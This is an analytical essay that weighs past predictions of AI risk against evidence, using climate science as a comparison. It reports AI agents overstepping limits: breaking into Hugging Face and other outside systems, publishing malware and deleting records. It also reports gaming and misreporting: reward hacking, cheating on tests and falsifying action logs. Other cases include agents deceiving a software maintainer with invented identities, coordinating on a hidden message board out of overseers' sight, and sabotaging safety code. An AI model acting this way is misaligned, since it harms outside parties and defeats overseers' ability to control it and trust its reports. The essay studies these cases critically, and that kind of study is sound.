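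These writers were not all worried about the same thing, though there are links between them. Good knew Turing, Bostrom drew on Good and Omohundro, and two of the six researchers of 2016 later helped found the AI company Anthropic. But Turing and Good wrote about machines that become more capable than people, while Wiener and the researchers of 2016 wrote about machines that pursue the wrong objective. A reader can accept Wiener's argument and reject Good's intelligence explosion. The catastrophe Bostrom described would require the arguments of Wiener, Good and Omohundro all to be right.

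The early warnings about AI were also sparser than they seem in retrospect. Turing, Wiener and Good were eminent, but their warnings were short pieces outside their main work, and for most of the following decades few AI researchers published anything on the subject. In this they resemble Callendar, who was nearly alone in 1938. But Arrhenius, Callendar and Manabe all calculated the warming caused by added carbon dioxide, so each later estimate could correct the earlier ones, while the writers on AI had no common quantity to calculate.

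Their predictions are easier to assess in four parts.

| Prediction | Early statement | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine capability grows rapidly | Turing, Good | Systems match skilled people at difficult work |
| Systems exploit badly specified objectives | Wiener, *Concrete Problems* | A system earns its reward while defeating the purpose of the reward |
| Systems develop unintended goals, conceal what they do or disregard instructions | Omohundro, Bostrom | A system takes forbidden steps that no person directed, or hides them |
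| People lose control, with catastrophic harm | Turing, Good, Bostrom | People cannot stop a system, and enormous harm follows |

Each prediction goes further than the one above it and does not follow from it. Most were also conditional. For example, Omohundro wrote about robots built without special precautions, so a well-behaved robot built with those precautions would not prove him wrong.

### Forecasts of how fast AI would improve

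For decades, most predictions of when machine intelligence would arrive were too early. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems and who later became a prominent voice on AI risk, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would do better within about five years, but hospitals still train them.

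Some warnings of danger were also premature. Elon Musk wrote in 2014 that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most, but no such event happened in those ten years. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the model that November, and the delay had done little harm.

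More recent forecasters have instead tended to underestimate AI. Benjamin Todd, in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), scored eighteen months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

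Todd co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which says in *'Warning shots' for AI* that it has considered loss of control over AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016. He therefore has some stake in the finding, although the revenue and test scores don't depend on his opinion. Eighteen months is also short compared with the decades over which Hausfather and colleagues could test climate projections.

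The argument that AI risk can be dismissed because progress will soon stall now has a poor record. But optimists and the companies' own salesmen also predicted rapid progress, so it is no reason to believe the pessimists over them, or the reverse. Nor does it confirm Good's intelligence explosion. Companies use their models to help build the next ones, but people are still involved, and nobody has demonstrated the runaway improvement he described.

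### Systems that exploit their objectives

In reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. An early example was a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game around the time of *Concrete Problems*. It earned its reward by hitting targets along the course, so it circled and hit the same ones repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Current models do this in more elaborate ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) that was assigned to recreate a piece of software. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Before it did so, its chain of thought, the running text a model produces while working on a problem, included the question of whether this was allowed and the answer "We just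 need solve. Fine." OpenAI found that complex cheating of this sort increased during a training run, and that the training then reinforced it.

This prediction has come true more plainly than any other about AI behaviour. Wiener deserves more credit for it than the researchers of 2016, because they had already seen small systems cheat, just as climate modellers in the 1990s could already see the warming. One popular version of the prediction has held up poorly. In many stories, the machine takes a careless order literally because it can't tell what people mean, but the agent that copied the software had a fair idea of the objection and went ahead because training had rewarded passing the test.

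### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The most serious evidence about disregard of instructions and concealment comes from the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems, to decide what safeguards they needed. It ran them with reduced safeguards and meant them to work without the internet and mostly without contact with each other. Agents found ways around both restrictions. They built a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

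The first signs had appeared in May, during training. Late that month, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that agents were exchanging messages and had gained forbidden internet access, but the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know what the messages meant. Their repairs accidentally wiped the agents' message board. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had built a new one. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about seven weeks after the team first noticed the activity. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology reports that it rehearsed a loss-of-control emergency at an AI company in two exercises in 2025 and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. This modest, specific warning proved correct within about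 a year.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' records at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and no person directed the individual steps.

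The agents attacked Hugging Face largely for a narrow reason, to find out how a test's automatic scorer worked. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Nearly all the tasks that came up on the message board were from this group. Agents working on them found a shortcut to the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got there. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores at all.

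Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized". Yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew joined in quickly. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, never a human overseer.

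Some of this closely fits Omohundro's argument. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own task and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group later. But many of the agents also did something that contradicts his argument and that nobody on the list of famous warnings had predicted. Omohundro expected systems to protect themselves so that they could reach their goals, whereas these agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others.

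The harm was limited. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and "a limited set of internal datasets", but that the company had found no changes to its public models. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, though agents had also gained full control of one of its research clusters. For the outside investigation, three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mainly at one week in July. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

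### What the UN panel concluded

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, in September 2026, to the incident. The panel relied on the two companies' accounts, the outside investigation and earlier research, so its conclusions are a judgement on the same facts rather than further evidence. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio recalls that researchers had long warned about the combination of three conditions: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it. In this incident, all three were present in a real system.

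The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson is that today's training can produce agents with their own goals that can break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. Better security would have contained these agents, but the panel worries about later ones that understand the safeguards and can plan around them.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes the incident in its summary as an unusually clear real-world warning, but of only "one possible route" to losing control. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe case and does not predict that one will happen. It also does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable.

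OpenAI failed to direct and constrain its agents for weeks, which is part of what the panel means by loss of control. The company could stop them once it knew what was happening, so a large part of the problem was that it hadn't noticed. Better monitoring could do much to correct that.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a fault in a model. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) adds that talk of rogue agents can obstruct the official investigations into OpenAI. These are good reasons to hold OpenAI responsible, but weak security only explains how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them kept attacking another company after noting that they had no permission.

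### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute

Similar incidents happened elsewhere, though on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name, copied its users' data and deleted records. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

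Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this at face value. It then tested the explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. OpenAI changed its view in the same direction. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and later understood that misaligned strategies had driven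 it.

But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to hide anything. The case is closer to the danger Wiener described, a machine that single-mindedly pursues the purpose people put into it, than to the one Bostrom described.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the internet connection was deliberate this time, and the usual cyber safeguards were again off. In its August report, quoted by Willison (2026), the institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test runs and said it knew of no harm to anyone. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) reports that, among other things, agents tried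 to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. This deception was aimed at a person, whereas the deception at OpenAI had been aimed at a scoring program.

In "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario with Claude Mythos 5 and told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

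### The case for doubt

Sceptics can fairly ask how much to infer from so few cases. Anthropic's first review of its records found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth among records the first search had missed, and a much wider search of about 481 million records then found no others as serious. The situations were also strange, because the companies had switched off safeguards and instructed the models to attack something, and some of the tasks had no permitted solution. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Eoin Higgins argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI's agents were not properly restricted and took a logical route to an outside server, and that panicked commentators repeated a story that flatters the industry by making its products sound powerful. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls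 the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that one popular account made the agents sound far too human.

The complaint about language is right, and it applies to some of the warnings too. Words like "swarm" and "collective" came from the agents' own messages, but a model trained on human writing will produce such words whether or not the agents have anything like a group intention. The argument that the incidents were rare is weaker. In most of those 481 million records, the model had no opportunity to break into anything, and a fault that is rare across all the records can still be common in the situation that triggers it. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

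The tests were artificial, which also matters, but less than it would have before 2026. Earlier evidence of misaligned behaviour came largely from invented scenarios with nothing real at stake, but this time real companies lost data. The unusual conditions won't stay unusual either. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar ability soon, and criminals who use them will not add safeguards.

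Encouragingly, people found the faults and corrected them. Newer Claude models reason less selectively, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. Beck thought this ordinary trial and error impossible for the gravest hazards, but it worked here, though late. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned it of anything so severe, and another of its new monitors would have missed the worst incident because that monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

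Some sceptics accept that AI systems will misbehave but deny that this could lead to extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in response to a public statement of May 2023 that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that AI depends on people for its power stations, chips and cables, so a superintelligent system would have reason to preserve humanity. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which they say is a long way off and would give people many chances to intervene before it arrived. No country has come near such an economy, so the argument still carries weight against a sudden extinction caused by AI acting alone. It is weaker against catastrophes that many people would survive. It also assumes that people will notice the chances to intervene and act on them. At OpenAI, somebody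 noticed the agents' messages in May, but the tests continued in July.

### Why nobody can confirm the catastrophe in advance

80,000 Hours says that arguments that were once theoretical are "now being borne out by reality", which is true of the arguments about capability and reward hacking. AI agents have also knowingly gone beyond their instructions, and some have falsified records or deceived people. There is less evidence that they acquire lasting goals of their own. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the episode a "textbook-perfect" case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. That seems right, but wanting to pass a test is quite different from wanting to rule. Nobody has permanently lost control of an AI system, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping control.

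The predictions that have come true make the predicted catastrophe more credible, because it would be very unlikely if they had failed. But they can't confirm it in the way that early warming confirmed the greenhouse calculation. The same equation gives the forcing at today's carbon dioxide level and at twice that level, so half a degree of warming tests the theory that predicts three degrees. No such equation links agents that people could stop to agents that they can't. The catastrophe depends on a system being able to defeat the people overseeing it, and every observation so far comes from systems that could not. In this respect, it is more like the collapse of the Atlantic circulation than the rise in temperature.

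Bostrom's treacherous turn makes the difficulty worse. If a capable system hides its aims until it can't be stopped, its good behaviour before then proves little. The agents of 2026 instead wrote down what they were doing in text that investigators could read, long before they could have resisted being switched off. That is some evidence against a turn without warning. A believer can reply that only the clumsy cases come to light, which may be true, but someone who counts both open misbehaviour and its absence as support for the theory is no longer testing it. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, takes a middle position, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get.

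The danger would look smaller if serious misbehaviour kept falling as models became more capable, especially in situations they could not tell from real use. The evidence so far is mixed. The newer Claude models do better than Mythos 5, but OpenAI finds that its models' reward hacking grows more complex as they improve. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, report that misuse of AI, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable harm, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "remain insufficiently understood".

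In its preliminary report in July 2026, the UN panel warned governments of the evidence dilemma, in which clear evidence may come too late. Bengio said at the launch, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That statement is weak by itself, since science cannot guarantee that an aircraft will not crash either. But aviation engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of flights and from tests of each part. Nobody can do the same for loss of control over AI, so any estimate has to rest on what researchers can measure in the systems themselves.

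## Does AI risk have a measurable mechanism like the greenhouse effect?

Physicists can trace carbon dioxide from a power station to a rise in temperature, with a measurement and a formula at nearly every step. AI researchers can measure the computing power that goes into a model, the quality of its predictions, the tasks it can finish and how often it cheats, but a formula connects only the first two. Nobody has a formula linking a model's abilities or its cheating to people losing control of it.

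### The two chains side by side

| Climate (unit) | What leads to the next link | AI (unit) | What leads to the next link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes of CO2) | The carbon cycle, well measured | Computing power (arithmetic operations) | Scaling laws, fitted to experiments |
| Concentration (ppm) | The physics of radiation | Model performance (prediction error, index points) | Trends only |
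| Forcing (W/m²) | Energy balance, with a range for feedbacks | Task ability (hours of human work) | No theory |
| Temperature (°C) | Good theory for heat and sea level, poor for economic loss | Tendency to misbehave (per cent of test runs) | No theory |
| Damage (deaths, money) | No agreed theory of collapse | Incidents (number, severity) | No theory |
| Collapse of civilisation (no cases) | | Large-scale harm from loss of control (no cases) | |

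Anyone can check the first links in the climate mechanism by hand. People emit about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and plants, soils and oceans take up a little more than half. Every 7.8 billion tonnes that stay in the air raise the concentration by 1 ppm, so it should rise by about 2.5 ppm a year, which is close to the rise measured at Mauna Loa. The logarithmic formula then gives the forcing, and the warming can be estimated from the forcing, within a range that reflects uncertainty about clouds.

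The AI factors form less of a causal chain than they appear to in the table. More carbon dioxide causes more forcing, but being better at finishing tasks does not by itself make a model more likely to misbehave. A weak model could cheat constantly while a very capable one behaves well. Serious harm requires ability, a bad tendency and an opportunity at the same time, so someone who had measured all three would still need a theory of how they combine.

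### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Developers score the predictions with a quantity called loss, which is lower when the model gave more probability to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version of this scaling law in 2022:

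L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data were, because text is not perfectly predictable. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

Hoffmann's team trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives this model a loss of 1.94, which means that its predictions of the next token were on average about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take a hundred times as much computation and lower the loss to 1.81, equivalent to about six equally likely tokens.

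This is a real law in the sense that people can use it to make testable predictions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the constants come from fitting a curve to experiments with one kind of model and one body of text. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reanalysed Hoffmann's data in 2024, the 1.69 became 1.82 and the exponent for data rose from 0.28 to 0.37. Physicists can measure how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs each wavelength and calculate the forcing from that, but nobody can work out the exponents for a new kind of model without training some examples first.

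Loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, but on one reasoning test earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 suddenly reversed the trend. To measure general ability, Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, so the ranking depends on which tests the index includes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

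Trends in AI capability can also shift when developers change their methods. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence that three had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody could have predicted that acceleration from the 2022 scaling law. By contrast, new engineering methods do not change the forcing from a given rise in carbon dioxide.

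### How long a task AI can finish

The testing organisation METR measures ability in a unit that is easier to grasp. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve, which one can write as:

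p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of finishing a task that takes a person time t, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, and an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 17.4 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data. The first figure could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people sixteen hours or more. METR considers measurements above sixteen hours on these tasks unreliable.

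METR therefore added much longer tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. On the older tasks, it had doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At the newer rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with sevenfold at the older rate.

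The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Climatologists similarly know how much the Earth has warmed better than they know its average temperature.

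A more awkward problem is that equal steps on the time-horizon scale, unlike equal steps in watts or degrees, don't represent equal amounts of what is being measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

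Most of METR's tasks are also self-contained, with answers that a computer can check. The November update added some that need judgement, and the models did worse on them. One task was to design new AI tests for METR's researchers to use. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

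Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) is much more critical. It compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on research work inside the companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. METR had warned that horizons would vary enormously between kinds of work, so the gap doesn't refute its measurements, but it does show that they are a poor guide to messier jobs. Horizons on real work would grow 33-fold in only about eighteen months if they doubled every 3.6 months, as on the tests, but Naam finds that they have grown far more slowly.

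### How often models misbehave

Cheating can make even measurements of a model's ability unreliable. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50 per cent horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

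Other organisations measure the cheating itself. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

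Differences this large can help a customer choose a model. They also count against the idea that more capable models must misbehave more, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable and cheated least. But an average can hide differences between scenarios. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent.

The measured rates also depend heavily on who measures them and how. Earlier audits of cybersecurity tests had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all records and 3.4 per cent of successful ones, but *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found it in 37.1 per cent of the successes of 22 models. Explicit warnings reduced the models' overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but made four of them cheat more. The US standards agency NIST describes its figures as what its tool detected and makes no absolute claim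 about any model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its results as lower bounds because the institute's automated monitor may miss some cases.

A rate of misbehaviour is specific to a model in a particular situation, under a particular kind of inspection. That would be manageable if the model behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Ångström's tube represented the atmosphere poorly, but the carbon dioxide inside it behaved the same way whether or not anyone was measuring it.

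METR therefore treats the faults it could see in GPT-5.6 Sol as partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported them. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. One incident at OpenAI involved an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. On its own, this reasoning makes every result alarming. METR avoids that by explaining how deep access to a company's internal systems would help settle the matter. Investigators could compare cheating in tests with cheating in everyday work, where a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. If the two rates matched, a low rate of cheating in tests would be much better evidence of good behaviour.

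### From misbehaviour to loss of control

Researchers have found one connection between small faults and grave ones. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that had learned about ways to cheat and then trained on programming exercises where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to do other harmful things, such as sabotaging code for safety research in 12 per cent of attempts. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated, but most of the graver misbehaviour disappeared. The connection is important, but it is hard to turn into a general law because a sentence in a prompt can largely remove it.

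Counting incidents in the world has a different difficulty, because the total depends on where people looked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades cases by how near they came to a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running without permission. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the logs. METR judges that a rogue deployment able to survive a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities. This is a sensible scale of severity, but 18 of the cases came from METR's own tests, and nobody knows how many opportunities agents had to misbehave in the settings that produced the rest.

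The risk of losing control of an AI system depends on how capable it is compared with whoever oversees it. Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger if people used a series of progressively stronger models to check one another. Even then, the success rate would be about 52 per cent in a debate and only 9 to 14 per cent in the other games, which involved lying, hidden flaws in code and a simulated conflict.

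This is the nearest thing AI has to a formula for the missing link. It has a unit and a curve, and other researchers can repeat the games. But the results differ too much between the four games to amount to one law. People who run a company can also restrict a system's access or switch it off in ways the games don't allow. Nobody has shown that a gap in Elo points predicts when oversight of a real system will fail.

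### The objection that there is no model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast *EconTalk* in 2023 that nobody had produced a model of existential risk from AI after about twenty years of serious discussion. He said people may dislike the models of climate change or Covid, but they can examine the assumptions and test the results against data. He invited those who worry about AI to produce a model that can be checked in the same way.

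In one sense the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already built a model. He broke the danger into six steps, from people being able to build highly capable AI agents by 2070 to humans permanently losing power, and estimated the probability of each step if the earlier ones happen. His figures were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate above 10 per cent. The breakdown lets critics see which step they dispute, but the inputs are Carlsmith's judgements, so data can't correct the model as Cowen wanted. Small disagreements about the inputs also compound. Cutting each of the six figures by a third would bring the result below half a per cent.

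Engineers have estimated the probability of accidents that had never happened from the rates of smaller failures that had. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in a hundred times, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten thousand times. The US government's Reactor Safety Study used this method in 1975 to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In January 1979 the nuclear regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary, partly because of its treatment of uncertainty. Two months later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and operator error as important dangers, and both contributed to the accident. It was better at finding weak points than at estimating the overall probability of a meltdown.

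The method fits AI badly. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system can discover new ways to fail. Its safeguards are also not independent, as two pumps may be, because an agent that gets past one may then look for a way around the next. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to trace each path from an ability to a harm, record their assumptions, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten.

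*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best current methods, although the European Union's code of practice for AI requires developers to use them. Most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. The paper compares two ways to improve it. One estimates the likelihood and harm of particular scenarios. The other uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, so a new test result or incident changes the estimates for later events.

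Cowen's complaint therefore still partly holds. Models of AI risk exist, but researchers have hardly tested them against data. They could test parts of them soon, for example by predicting how often agents will escape a restricted environment, or how many days a company will take to notice, and comparing the predictions with next year's incidents. That would not test the final step to catastrophe. The lack of a tested model is not evidence that the danger is small, and it weakens optimistic forecasts as much as pessimistic ones.

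### Probabilities of extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on a record of similar events, as car insurers do, or on a theory, as astronomers do when they calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. They have neither for extinction from AI, so they must rely on personal judgement. They can show that they are good at predicting elections because elections keep happening, but nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and should not restrict people's freedom based on these estimates.

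They are right about the numbers. A figure such as 5 per cent looks like a measurement, but it is not as well supported as a climate sensitivity of 3 °C. Their argument is weaker for the earlier links. A regulator can use a rate of cheating, or the time a company takes to notice a break-in, without taking a view on extinction. The argument also leaves governments to decide whether to act, because doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is small or the available measures would not help.

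### The weak links in the climate chain

If every link needed a tested formula, climate science would fall short on the link from warming to economic damage. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, long assumed that losses rise with the square of the temperature increase. In the 2016 version of his model, warming of T degrees costs 0.236 × T² per cent of the world's output, or 2.1 per cent at 3 °C and 8.5 per cent at 6 °C. The second figure looks very small, since six degrees is roughly the difference between the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate. No physical law requires the square, and economists have almost no evidence about damage at such high temperatures. Robert Pindyck, another economist, wrote in 2013 that such damage functions were made up.

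Newer studies use weather and economic records from many countries, but their results vary widely. A prominent one in *Nature* estimated a 19 per cent loss of income by mid-century. The journal retracted it in December 2025, after other economists showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan strongly affected the results. Scientists understand some kinds of damage much better, such as flooding from rising seas. But the probability of collapse is as much a matter of judgement as the probability of losing control over AI.

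AI risk is still more uncertain than climate risk. Tested physics explains how greenhouse gases raise temperature, and most people would consider several degrees of warming serious even without an agreed figure for its cost. The formulas for AI predict only loss, a measure of a model's error that few people outside the field care about. Beyond loss, researchers have useful measurements but no theory connecting them.

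### Weitzman's argument from ignorance

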